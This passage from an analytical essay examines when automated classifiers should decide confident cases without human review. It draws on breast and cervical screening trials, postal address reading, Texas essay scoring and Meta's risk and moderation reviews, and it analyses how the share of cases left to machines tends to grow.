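The machine may be better than people at these cases. In bands A and B, people would make 110 errors and the machine makes 65, so giving those bands to people would mean 7,000 more readings and 45 more mistakes. Letting people decide with the machine's help doesn't necessarily prevent the extra mistakes. The students in Wiczorek and colleagues' study would have done better by following every cue. With the less accurate cues, their sensitivity (d′) in the last block was 1.46, and following every cue would have given 1.93. With the more accurate cues, the figures were 2.39 and 3.03.

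These are strong arguments about the number of errors, at least where the machine is more accurate than a human. Confidence does not guarantee that it is. The software in Bernstein and colleagues' mammography study would have cleared some cancers that radiologists had caught.

The arguments are weaker on whether anyone would discover the errors. People's mistakes vary from one reviewer to another, while a model can repeat the same mistake on every similar case, so its 65 errors could all fall on customers of one bank or speakers of one dialect. A person who reads a case can also expose a machine error, even if people are less accurate overall. If human and machine mistakes were unrelated within each band, a person who read bands A and B without seeing the machine's answers would disagree with it on about 172 of the 7,000 cases, including about 64 of its 65 errors.

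A second expert could then settle the 172 disagreements. Finding one machine error this way would take about 110 first readings, compared with 16 readings to prevent one error in the deferred bands. In practice it would take more, because people and machines tend to fail on the same cases. Few organisations would pay to have every case read this way, but they could afford it for an audit sample.

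### What evidence would decide

Whether a person should check confident cases with the machine's answer in view depends on three rates. Let e be the machine's error rate on those cases, r the share of its errors that the person corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the person spoils. Checking reduces the number of errors only if

e · r > (1 − e) · f.

In the alarm experiment, the miss-prone device was silent on 72 trials and wrong on 32 of them. Students' checks removed about 30 errors but added about seven, because students wrongly reported a failure on 18% of the normal trials. In bands A and B of the five-band example, the machine's error rate, e, is only 0.93%. If reviewers corrected half of the machine's errors, they would still add more errors than they removed if they changed more than about one in 213 of its right answers to wrong ones. When a machine is that accurate,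 human review is hard to justify on error counts alone. If a miss does much more damage than a false alarm, the calculation should weight each error by the harm it causes, which could reverse the result.

An organisation can't estimate e, r or f from its deferred cases. It needs human answers on the confident ones, and a source of truth independent of both the machine and the reviewer. It also needs many cases, because errors are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the machine is more accurate than people in bands A and B, the organisation would need people to read about 4,600 of those cases, again assuming unrelated mistakes. Experts would then have to establish the truth only in the roughly 110 cases where the machine and the people disagreed.

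The need for human review also depends on how soon, and for which decisions, outcomes become known without it. A shop that approves a fraudulent purchase will often hear about it when the cardholder disputes the charge, so it can track how often it approves fraud without using a reviewer. It learns much less about the honest customers it turned away. In cancer screening, researchers can follow patients whose scans the software tagged normal and count the cancers that appear, but by then the hospital may have replaced the scanner or the software. When outcomes are this slow, an accuracy figure from before launch may describe a system no longer in use, and a hospital needs people to read some of the cleared scans even if the software is better at reading them.

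## Evidence from medical screening

Breast screening has produced the largest field tests of software that clears the cases it is confident about. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, although fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. In most of the trials, people still read the mammograms that the software had cleared. This protected the women and revealed some cancers that the software had missed, but the trials only partly tested a system in which nobody reads those mammograms.

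| Study | What happened to the cases the machine rated safest | Who still read them |
|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, Germany | The software tagged them "normal" | Two radiologists |
| AITIC, Spain | The AI strategy counted them as normal | Nobody in the AI strategy, but two radiologists in a parallel standard reading |
| MASAI, Sweden | They went to one reader instead of two | One radiologist |
| MAVARIC, Britain (cervical smears) | The machine marked them "no further review" | Laboratory staff, who also read the slides by hand |

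### PRAIM: tagged normal but still read

The PRAIM study ran at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 461,818 women. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the AI software.

The software has two cut-offs. It tags the least suspicious exams "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. If a radiologist judges one of the most suspicious exams unsuspicious, a "safety net" alert appears and marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist can accept or dismiss the suggestion. The software gives no advice on the exams in between (a "reject option"). Radiologists made every decision, so PRAIM tested the software as a decision aid.

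Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled about the same share of women for further tests, 3.7% with the AI and 3.8% without. Much of the gain probably came from the AI's safety-net alerts. Radiologists diagnosed 204 of the AI group's 1,679 cancers after accepting an alert, although the second reader might have caught some of those anyway. A hospital could get this benefit while still having radiologists read every mammogram.

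The software tagged 262,055 exams as normal, or 56.7% of the total. Radiologists found 45 cancers among them, which was 1.6% of all the cancers found in the study. The false omission rate, the share of cases cleared as negative that are in fact positive, was therefore at least 0.017%, or about one in 5,800. The true rate is higher if the radiologists also missed cancers in these exams.

With two readers per exam, radiologists made an average of about 11,600 readings for each of those 45 cancers, or roughly 126 hours of work at 39 seconds per reading. They also recalled 68 women from this group for every cancer they found, compared with about seven in the study as a whole. Few screening programmes starting from scratch would choose to use their radiologists' time this way.

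The radiologists may not have checked these exams as carefully as the others, though. Those using the AI viewer spent a mean of 39 seconds on an exam tagged normal and 67 seconds on one without the tag. Normal exams are easier to read, but the tag may also have encouraged radiologists to hurry. Radiologists in the AI group found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 exams tagged normal, compared with 2.3 in the control group, where radiologists submitted their reports without the AI viewer. These rates come from only 20 and 25 cancers, and the groups were not randomised, so the difference could be due to chance or to differences between the exams. The AI group's radiologists also recalled a slightly larger share of the women whose exams were tagged normal, which doesn't suggest carelessness. But if the tag did make radiologists less thorough, the count of 45 leaves out some cancers that a careful reader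 would have found.

### The calculation with nobody reading

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams tagged normal. The AI group would have missed the 20 cancers that its radiologists found in those exams. Its detection rate would have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, instead of 17.6% higher, and its recall rate would have been 15.0% lower.

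The small loss is encouraging, but the 16.7% gain combines the effects of two changes from ordinary reading. The safety net finds more cancers and leaving exams unread misses some, so the overall gain doesn't show that leaving exams unread is harmless. Leaving them unread misses the 20 cancers, but saves time and avoids recalls.

Reading time would fall by less than the 56.7% cut in the number of readings. In the AI group, exams tagged normal made up 59% of the total but only about 46% of the reading time, judging by the published averages. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would have made the same decisions on the remaining exams, just as learning-to-defer theory treats human decisions as fixed. But the radiologists made those decisions while still reading large numbers of normal mammograms.

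### Radiologists who chose when to use the AI

In PRAIM, radiologists could choose their viewer for each exam, and an exam counted as part of the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted a report through the AI viewer. Women were therefore not randomly assigned to the two groups.

The worklist showed the normal tags before anyone opened an exam, and the AI viewer had a tab that showed only the exams tagged normal, for quick reading. Some radiologists read those exams in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which the researchers had not expected. These radiologists switched because the AI viewer couldn't enlarge all four images at once for much of the study, and its annotations were awkward to show at the meetings where colleagues discuss suspicious cases.

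The AI group therefore contained more easy exams. The software tagged 59.4% of exams in the AI group as normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group. A simple comparison of the two groups would have made the AI look worse at finding cancer than it was, because its group had fewer cancers to find.

Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan to correct for this. They estimated each exam's chance of ending up in the AI group, based on which radiologists read it and whether it had a normal tag. They gave the most weight to exams that were about equally likely to end up in either group, and little weight to exams from radiologists who almost always or almost never used the AI.

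Before the correction, the AI group's detection rate was about 8% higher than the control group's, and its recall rate was 16% higher. After it, detection was 17.6% higher and recall was 2.5% lower. The change in recall is surprising, since a group with more easy exams should have had fewer recalls before the correction. Perhaps the radiologists who used the AI most also tended to recall more women.

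The team tried several other methods of correction and got similar results. They also ran the analysis on a placebo intervention, which should show no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8%. But the confidence interval for that test ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so a sizeable bias could remain. The correction also accounts only for whether an exam was tagged normal. If radiologists switched viewers for the most worrying untagged exams, it would not remove the resulting bias. The result is good evidence that this AI did not make screening worse, but weaker evidence for the exact size of the gain.

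### AITIC: counted as normal without a reader

The Spanish trial AITIC came closer to testing a system that closes cases alone. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues describe it in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026). Between March 2022 and January 2024, 31,301 women had their mammograms assessed in two ways. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every exam without AI. In the AI strategy, software first gave each exam a score from 1 to 10. Exams scoring 7 or less counted as normal without a human reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help.

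According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, a summary of the trial, the software rated 19,917 exams as low risk. This cut the number of readings by 63.6%, from 62,602 to 22,768. The AI strategy found 228 cancers, or 7.3 per 1,000 women, compared with 198, or 6.3 per 1,000, for the standard strategy.

The AI strategy also recalled more women, 5.5% compared with 4.8%, a relative rise of 14.8%. The trial tested whether the new strategy was "noninferior", meaning no worse than the old one by more than a margin of 5%. The recall rate did not meet this standard, according to the paper's abstract, although Allegretto reported in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it did.

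Roughly 220 more women were recalled and 30 more had cancer, and about 13% of recalled women had cancer under both strategies. Cancer was more common in the radiologists' queue, which could have made them readier to recall women, as could the AI's marks on the images. But with digital breast tomosynthesis, recall stayed about the same even though the software cleared slightly more of those exams, so higher prevalence probably doesn't fully explain the increase.

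### Eleven cancers in the low-risk group

The AI strategy found 54 cancers that the standard strategy missed, and it missed 24 that the standard strategy found. Eleven of those 24 were in exams that the software had rated low risk, and the other 13 were in exams that radiologists had read with the AI's help.

*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, compares 11 cancers missed with the AI to 54 missed without it. This leaves out 13 other cancers missed with the AI. The correct comparison is 24 to 54, which still favours the AI by a wide margin.

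But neither comparison isolates the effect of leaving exams unread. The 54 extra cancers came from exams that people read with AI support, and a hospital could use that support and still have people read every exam. If radiologists had also read the low-risk exams as they did in the standard strategy, the number of cancers found would have risen from 228 to 239. With two readers per exam, finding each of those 11 cancers would have taken about 3,600 readings.

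ScreenPoint Medical says that 91% of the missed cancers, apparently 10 of the 11, had been flagged by only one of the two standard readers. A single reader chosen at random might therefore have flagged about six. The cancers were probably subtle, and a programme that used one reader instead of two would probably have missed several even without AI.

The type of scan also seems to matter. Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis exams, although these made up fewer than half of the low-risk group. The published percentages work out to about one known cancer in 1,000 low-risk tomosynthesis exams and about one in 5,400 low-risk ordinary digital mammograms. The second figure is close to PRAIM's one in 5,800, which also came from ordinary mammograms. With so few cancers, the gap could be partly chance, but a hospital should not assume that a threshold tested on one type of scan will be as safe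 on another.

All the women in AITIC also had the standard reading, so none depended on the software alone. ScreenPoint Medical states on its page that neither its American clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use.

The 63.6% reduction applies only to screening readings, which are a small part of a breast radiologist's job. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) estimated that reading screening mammograms takes 6.5 of the 70.7 person-years that breast radiologists in Norway work annually, or 9%. Assessing recalled women takes another 6.2 person-years. If AITIC's results applied there, radiologists would save about 4.1 person-years of reading and spend 0.9 more on recalls. The net saving would be about 4.5% of their total work, and probably less, because the exams the AI clears are quicker to read.

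### MASAI and interval cancers

MASAI has the strongest design of these trials because it assigned women at random and followed them for two years. Its software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. MASAI therefore tested removing only the second reader, while AITIC's AI strategy removed both. Jessie Gommers, MASAI's first author, says in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) that the results do not support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist still has to read each exam.

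The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the AI (82 cases) and 1.76 without it (93 cases), in groups of about 53,000 women each.

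That is 12% fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. ecancer's article presents it as a reduction, which the data don't establish. The trial did establish that the AI strategy was not more than 20% worse, the margin the researchers had set. The AI strategy also found a larger share of all the known cancers at screening, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women.

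The interval cancer rate is a better test than the detection rate because finding more cancers is not always an improvement. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding them leads only to unnecessary treatment. This is a particular concern for ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. In PRAIM, it accounted for about 60% of the extra cancers found, which came to one per 1,000 women. In AITIC, the AI strategy found 35% more in situ cancers but only 10% more invasive ones.

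Interval cancers grow enough to be noticed within a couple of years of a screening, and they are often more aggressive than cancers found at screening. The number of women later diagnosed with interval cancers should fall if the extra cancers an AI finds are dangerous ones, and rise if the AI is clearing women who have dangerous cancers.

This matters most for exams that nobody reads, because a cancer in one of them leads to no recall and no biopsy. *ESR Essentials* (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025), the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations on AI, advises programmes to monitor recall, biopsy and detection rates. These rates help detect a change in how radiologists work, but all three could stay steady while the software cleared a few more exams with cancer each year.

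The double reading that protected women in AITIC also prevents the study from supplying this evidence. When the standard readers found a cancer that the AI strategy had missed, the woman received treatment, so nobody can tell whether the cancer would have become an interval cancer. PRAIM's first results came too early to include interval cancers, which the team planned to examine after two to three years.

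### How large a trial would have to be

The number of interval cancers is also an insensitive measure of screening accuracy. ecancer cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted only 20% to 30% of these cancers on the previous mammogram. Most of the rest would have appeared regardless of who read the exam, which makes a small increase in missed cancers hard to detect.

If all 11 cancers in AITIC's low-risk group had become interval cancers, they would have added 0.35 per 1,000 women screened, an increase of a fifth over the rate in MASAI's control group. A trial would need about 250,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, nearly five times as many as MASAI had. PRAIM's 45 cancers would add only 0.1 per 1,000, and detecting that would take about three million women in each group. Some of the missed cancers would also be found at the next screening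 round instead of becoming interval cancers, which would make the effect even harder to detect.

So even if a programme passes a trial as large as MASAI, the results may not show whether leaving its safest exams unread causes a small amount of harm. They would show only that the harm is not large. Whether that is enough depends on what the radiologists do with the time they save.

The threshold would also have to be different from MASAI's. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study published in 2026, says that MASAI gave all exams scoring 1 to 9 to a single reader. In the study's data, an older version of a commercial system gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers. If MASAI's software behaved similarly, about one in eight of those cancers would have been in the single-reader group. Removing the last reader from that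 group would be far riskier than AITIC's approach, which cleared exams only up to a score of 7.

The same study found that only about 45% of interval cancers had received the top score. A newer version of the software gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, but did no better than the old one on interval cancers. An upgrade that looks like a clear improvement on cancers that radiologists can find may therefore do little for the ones they miss.

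### AutoPap: a machine that cleared slides alone

Cervical screening laboratories faced the same choice in the 1990s. Their staff examined smears under a microscope for abnormal cells, and most were normal. In 1995 the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, approved a machine called AutoPap for quality control. In December 1997 laboratories could still use it only to recheck smears that people had read as negative, according to *Appendix B. Automated Rescreening of Pap Smear Slides*.

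NeoPath, the maker of AutoPap, wanted the system to read Pap smear slides first and clear some of them without human review. Citeline's *In Brief* reports that an FDA advisory panel rejected this in September 1996 and that the company came back with new data. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* describes a study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, in which AutoPap reduced both missed disease and false alarms compared with ordinary practice.

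The FDA approved the new use on 5 May 1998. According to the approval text in BEUDAMED's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, the system identifies up to 25% of the slides it successfully processes as needing no further review and selects at least 15% for a second manual review. Laboratories were not to use it on slides they had designated "high risk".

American regulators therefore accepted medical decisions without a human reader more than 25 years before AITIC reported its results. They limited the share of slides that could be decided this way, required extra human checking of other slides, and excluded the women most likely to have disease.

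### MAVARIC: the cleared slides did better than the assisted ones

The British trial *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) later tested a similar machine, FocalPoint, made by BD, which the FDA now lists as the holder of AutoPap's approval. The trial studied samples from about 73,000 women in Greater Manchester. Two-thirds of the slides had both a manual reading and an automation-assisted one, in which a machine showed staff the parts of the slide most likely to contain abnormal cells. The worse result determined the woman's care. FocalPoint processed half of these slides, and a rival system that did not clear any slides processed the rest.

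FocalPoint marked 4,569 of 20,882 slides (21.9%) as needing no further review. Ten of those came from women with precancerous changes serious enough to treat, about 3.1% of all such cases among the FocalPoint slides. By design, the trial included some samples from clinics that investigate abnormal results. Among routine screening samples, the machine would have missed fewer than 1% of these cases, which supports the FDA's decision to exclude high-risk slides.

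As in PRAIM, the count is a minimum. Women whose slides looked negative generally returned to routine screening without further investigation, so the trial could not count disease that both the machine and the manual readers had missed.

Automation-assisted reading, in which people read slides with the machine's help, found 8% fewer of the serious cases than manual reading did. In most of the missed cases, staff failed to recognise abnormal cells that the machine had shown them. Assisted reading made staff 60% to 80% more productive, but they generally found it more monotonous than reading by hand. Kitchener and colleagues advised against introducing it but thought that "no further review" was worth considering as a way to save staff time. The English screening programme then approved "no further review", according to LabMedica's *Automated Cervical Cancer Screening Technology Identifies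 All Clear Samples*.

### What happens to readers over years

None of these trials shows how radiologists would change if software permanently took over the normal mammograms. In PRAIM and MASAI, radiologists still read those mammograms. In AITIC, the screening unit still had to double-read every exam for the standard strategy, so its radiologists as a group kept seeing the ordinary mix of cases. Eisemann and colleagues point out that PRAIM collected its data while radiologists were still learning to use the AI, and that they may work with it differently as they get used to it.

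Familiarity with the software could make radiologists less careful or more careful. After seeing hundreds of exams correctly tagged as normal, they may start to spend ten seconds on such an exam instead of 39, and a second reader who does the same adds little protection. Or they may learn which kinds of cancer the software tends to miss and look harder for those. Kristina Lång, who leads MASAI, told AuntMinnie in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the team is studying how AI affects radiologists' performance and plans to look at outcomes in the next screening round.

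Vara updated PRAIM's AI models three times in about 20 months, so a study that followed readers for five years would probably span several versions of the software. Researchers would then have difficulty distinguishing changes in the readers from the effects of software updates.

The radiologists in the MASAI trial were moderately to highly experienced and had learned to read mammograms in a programme where people read every one. Their results may not apply to radiologists who join after software has started clearing half of the mammograms.

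## How the share of cases sent to humans shrinks

A hospital that adopts screening software can change the threshold after the trial ends. The FDA let AutoPap clear at most 25% of slides without further review, but an organisation with no such cap can raise the share of cases the software decides at any time.

Coverage creep is a gradual rise after launch in the share of cases the system decides itself, caused by cost pressure rather than new evidence of accuracy. It happens because managers see reviewers' wages in the accounts every month, while the errors reviewers would have prevented appear late, in someone else's records, or not at all. The confidence threshold is also a single number, which a manager can lower in a minute without buying software or retraining anyone.

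Human review can look unnecessary because reviewers usually agree with the machine. In band C of the five-band example, the machine is right 92% of the time and people are right 94% of the time. If the task is a yes-or-no decision and the machine's mistakes are unrelated to people's, they will agree on 87% of those cases. A manager could reasonably ask why the organisation pays for 1,500 reviews that change only 196 answers, 83 of them from right to wrong.

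Coverage, the share of cases the AI decides, is easier to raise than to lower again. Once an organisation has cut its staff to match a smaller queue, it has to hire and train people before it can send more cases to humans. Coverage can also rise without anyone changing the confidence threshold. If an update raises the model's scores across the board, more cases pass the threshold, whether or not the model has become more accurate.

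A rise in coverage is justified if the model has improved and the organisation has first remeasured the error rate on the cases that would move from people to the machine. A lower overall error rate isn't enough, because it mostly reflects cases the machine already decides. A rise can be justified even if the motive is to save money, which nearly every organisation that automates wants to do.

### What each step costs

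In the five-band example, each time coverage rises, the machine starts deciding a harder band of cases than the last. The table compares the machine's errors in each band with the errors people would have made on the same cases, assuming human error stays fixed.

| Rise in coverage | Reviews saved | Machine errors | Human errors | Extra errors per 1,000 reviews saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 85% (band C) | 1,500 | 120 | 90 | 20 |
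| 85% to 95% (band D) | 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| 95% to 100% (band E) | 500 | 200 | 125 | 150 |

Suppose a review costs £5 and a mistake costs £100. Skipping 1,000 reviews saves £5,000 in any band. The extra errors cost £2,000 in band C, £8,000 in band D and £15,000 in band E, so the organisation should raise coverage to 85% and no further.

If the manager learns of only one error in ten, the visible cost of the extra errors falls to £200, £800 and £1,500 per 1,000 reviews. Every step then looks profitable, including the one that removes the last reviewer.

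Combining two steps can hide a bad one, even when the manager knows about every error. Moving from 70% straight to 95% saves £12,500 in reviews and costs £11,000 in errors, for a gain of £1,500. Stopping at 85% would have gained £4,500, so the step from 85% to 95% loses £3,000. The risk-coverage curve doesn't make this loss obvious either, because it shows only averages.

All of this assumes that people stay equally accurate as their queue changes, which they may not.

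### The same calculation with mammograms

Real data show the same pattern. Bernstein and colleagues scored the mammograms in their study with Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer within a year. They published counts for many thresholds besides the two already described, which clear 36% and 75% of exams. These counts make it possible to calculate what is lost at each step.

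| Share of exams cleared | Extra cancers lost that radiologists had caught | Cancers lost per 10,000 extra exams cleared | False alarms avoided per cancer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 36% | 30 | 7 | 81 |
| 36% to 56% | 45 | 20 | 37 |
| 56% to 75% | 66 | 31 | 26 |
| 75% to 84% | 64 | 59 | 16 |
| 84% to 90% | 64 | 99 | 11 |

The software loses one cancer for about every 1,400 exams it takes off the radiologists' list in the first step, and one for about every 100 in the last. By the last step, it also avoids fewer unnecessary recalls of healthy women for each cancer it loses. A hospital that tracked only the average at 90% coverage would find 26 lost cancers per 10,000 cleared exams, about a quarter of the rate in the last step.

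Bernstein and colleagues measure the harm in three ways, two of which are false omission rates. The gross rate counts every cancer among the cleared exams. It is 0.12% (49 cancers) when the software clears 36% of exams and 0.26% (223 cancers) when it clears 75%. The net rate leaves out the cancers that radiologists had also missed, because the old system would not have found those either. It is 0.07% (30 cancers) when the software clears 36% of exams and 0.17% (141 cancers) when it clears 75%.

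The adjusted net rate also subtracts extra cancers that radiologists might find in the exams they still read. The main version assumes that they would find 30% of the cancers they had originally missed in those exams. When the software clears 75% of exams, they would find 20 of 66, reducing the loss from 141 cancers to 121. When the software clears 36%, they would find about 39 of 129, more than the 30 lost. The paper's abstract therefore estimates no additional missed cancers at that threshold.

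The 30% is hypothetical, but the share of exams the software can clear without a net loss of cancers depends on it. If radiologists found 10% of the cancers they had missed, the software could clear about 21% of exams. At 30% it could clear 36%, at 50% about 46%, and at 70% about 53%. The laboratory evidence on prevalence pointed to little more than 10%. A hospital that wanted the software to clear more exams could justify it on paper by assuming a higher figure, so the researchers suggest that regulators require a measurement of how radiologists' reading changes before a threshold is set this way.

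The 75% threshold comes from Youden's J, a standard formula that picks the cut-off with the highest total when the share of cancers flagged is added to the share of healthy exams cleared. The abstract calls it "mathematically optimal". Because only 864 of the exams were followed by cancer, the formula gives one missed cancer the same weight as about 131 healthy exams that a radiologist reads unnecessarily. At the English average of 69 seconds a reading, that is about two and a half hours of work, plus any unnecessary recalls. A hospital might accept that trade-off, but it should consider it before adopting the threshold.

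The pattern probably applies to other software, but the numbers may not. The study used one site and one model, and the model saw only two-dimensional images, while the radiologists sometimes also had tomosynthesis. In PRAIM, software tagged about 57% of exams as normal, and radiologists found one cancer for every 5,800 of those exams. With Mirai clearing 56%, there would be one cancer for every 850 cleared exams. A better model can therefore justify much higher coverage, provided someone has measured its errors.

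### Postal addresses

The US Postal Service uses machines to read nearly all addresses on envelopes, a task close to the problem Chow worked on in 1957. When a machine can't read an address, it sends a picture to a remote encoding centre, where a person types in what is missing. USPS's *Technology Enhancements Prompt Postal Service To Close Wichita Remote Encoding Center* reports that 55 centres handled 19 billion images a year in 1997, and that two centres handled 2.4 billion a year by the time of the announcement. Only the Salt Lake City centre has been open since 2014.

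Better recognition explains much of this. According to USPS (2024), the machines could read fewer than half of all addresses in the 1990s and can now read about 99%. The cases also became easier, because people sent far fewer handwritten letters. When other centres closed, the last one took over some of their harder work, such as addresses from more exotic places.

Cost affected how quickly the centres closed. John Rapp, a postal vice president, thought the Postal Service could no longer afford to wait for staff to leave on their own, according to Route Fifty's *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* (1999). The service closed 30 of the 55 centres between September 1999 and the end of 2001. WhatTheyThink's *Improved Recognition Technology To Save USPS $92.5 Million Annually* reported that one later upgrade was expected to save $92.5 million a year, mostly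 by reducing typing.

Mailing Systems Technology describes an incentive contract that gave the suppliers of the handwriting software part of the savings. Such a contract rewards higher coverage. Unless it also penalises misread addresses, a supplier can earn more by improving the software or by loosening the threshold.

The "read rate" in these accounts measures coverage, which is the share of addresses the machine accepts, whether or not it reads them correctly. The size of the improvement in accuracy is therefore unknown. Still, a looser threshold alone is very unlikely to have raised the read rate from under half to 99%, because misread addresses send letters to the wrong place, and carriers and householders would probably have noticed so many errors.

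### School essays in Texas

In spring 2023, people scored every written answer in Texas's STAAR tests, which pupils take in state schools. That December, an automated engine began scoring every answer first. The Texas Education Agency sends at least 25% of answers on to people, including those on which the engine has low confidence and those with unusual features. When a person scores an answer, that score is official. The share of answers scored by the engine alone therefore rose in one step, from zero to at most 75%, within a year.

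The state's main reason was cost. In The Gatesville Messenger's *Texas will use computers to grade written answers on STAAR exams*, an agency spokesperson said the new method was faster and cheaper. The Dallas Express, citing The Dallas Morning News, put the cost of human scoring at roughly $15 million to $20 million a year. TechSpot's *Texas is replacing thousands of human exam scorers with AI* reported that the agency had hired about 6,000 temporary scorers the year before and needed fewer than 2,000 under the new system.

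The agency tested the engine beforehand and measured it again afterwards, so this was not coverage creep. It first tried the engine on the spring 2023 answers, which people had already scored. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* later reported that the engine met all its performance criteria on a random sample of answers to every question. The engine did badly on the answers it had marked as low-confidence, which suggests that the threshold was sending people the right ones. These results support the claim that the engine scores about as well as people, but they don't show that accuracy improved. The state didn't need it to improve, since it aimed to get similar scores for less money.

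Critics suspect that the engine is too harsh. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, says in *STAAR Test Scores Are Low as We All Knew They Would Be* that about eight in ten written answers on one English exam scored zero in the first automated round, compared with about a quarter the previous spring, when people did the scoring. The agency replies that many pupils who sit the exam in the autumn are retaking it after failing. That could explain a large difference, but it is unknown whether it explains all of this one. The spring 2024 study can't settle the question because it covers a different group of pupils.

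The agency told The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* that it pauses the process, reprograms the engine and rescores every affected answer if an engine fails to match human scoring. That protection works only if people keep scoring enough answers to notice a problem. The 25% minimum is therefore worth more than the cost of the scorers suggests, and it would be the first thing to check for gradual reductions in later years.

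### Meta's product reviews

Before Meta launches a feature, it reviews the risks to privacy and safety. Until recently, people did almost all of these reviews. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (May 2025) reported, citing internal documents, that the company would soon automate up to 90% of them. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and receive an "instant decision" that listed the risks and what they had to fix before launch.

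Meta disputed part of this account. In *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, Meta's deputy privacy chief confirmed the use of AI but said some of the automation was fixed rules that people had written in advance. A rule that deletes data after a set period, for example, doesn't need an AI model.

The human share of the work then fell further. In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk team. AI would review "low-risk" updates, with people auditing them later, while people would still review products with high or novel risks, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). By March 2026, Meta aimed to make manual work "the fallback — not the default", according to Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer who had announced the job cuts,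 in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026).

Meta sorts reviews by how much harm a product could do, while a confidence threshold sorts them by how sure the machine is. If the system is confident that a feature is low-risk and it is wrong, specialists may not look at the feature until after launch. Meta's dividing line can also shift gradually, as a threshold can, because a company can widen its definition of "low-risk" without announcing a change in policy.

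Protti credits the new process with faster, more accurate and more consistent reviews. It also saves money, since he told staff the company no longer needed as many roles in some areas, according to Social Media Today. The evidence for better accuracy is thin. Protti's 2026 article says Meta does tens of thousands of reviews a year but gives neither the share that AI now decides nor an error rate. It says experts double-check the AI's work, but not whether they do so before launch or in a later audit. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the rise in the share AI decides is justified or is coverage creep.

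### Content moderation

Meta has also moved toward sending a smaller share of posts to human reviewers, starting with posts that seemed harmless. In a 2025 report quoted in Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, the company said it was using language models to take posts out of human review queues when it was "highly confident" that they broke no rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* then forecast a wider move to newer models over the next few years, with less human review.

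In March 2026, Meta required a model to beat its existing systems consistently in every test, including a comparison with its most experienced reviewers, before AI could take the lead in enforcement. By June, language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review, and Meta planned to raise that share to nine in ten for some kinds of content by the end of the year, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which relays Financial Times reporting.

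These are shares of the human queue, not of all posts. If people had been reviewing 2% of posts, halving their queue would raise coverage only from 98% to 99%. The extra 1% would be posts that an earlier system had selected for human review, so the number of extra errors per review saved could be high.

Sources inside Meta told the Financial Times that the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for the company's investments in AI. Meta denies that cost is the reason and cites quality instead. In its tests, the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. If those figures hold up, accuracy is also a reason to let the models decide more cases.

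But an average like that can't justify removing people from the hardest cases. Suppose a new model replaces the machine in the five-band example and makes 387 errors across all 10,000 cases, 13% fewer than the 445 that people would make. Its errors could break down as 15, 22, 80, 130 and 140 across bands A to E. It would make fewer errors than people in bands A, B and C, but 10 more in band D and 15 more in band E. The best policy would still send those two bands to people. Meta's published averages don't show whether people do better than its model on its hardest cases.

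Some Meta employees think the company has moved too fast. They told the Financial Times that the models removed or hid harmless posts and that Meta lacked good enough measures of their performance, which Meta rejects. In November, Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relayed a Guardian report in which staff described "skeleton teams", some at half their former size, and said that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. These accounts can't establish an error rate, and a system that made 13% fewer mistakes than people would still make many on billions of posts. But if it has become harder to get a wrong decision corrected, Meta has lost some of the complaints from which it would learn about errors.

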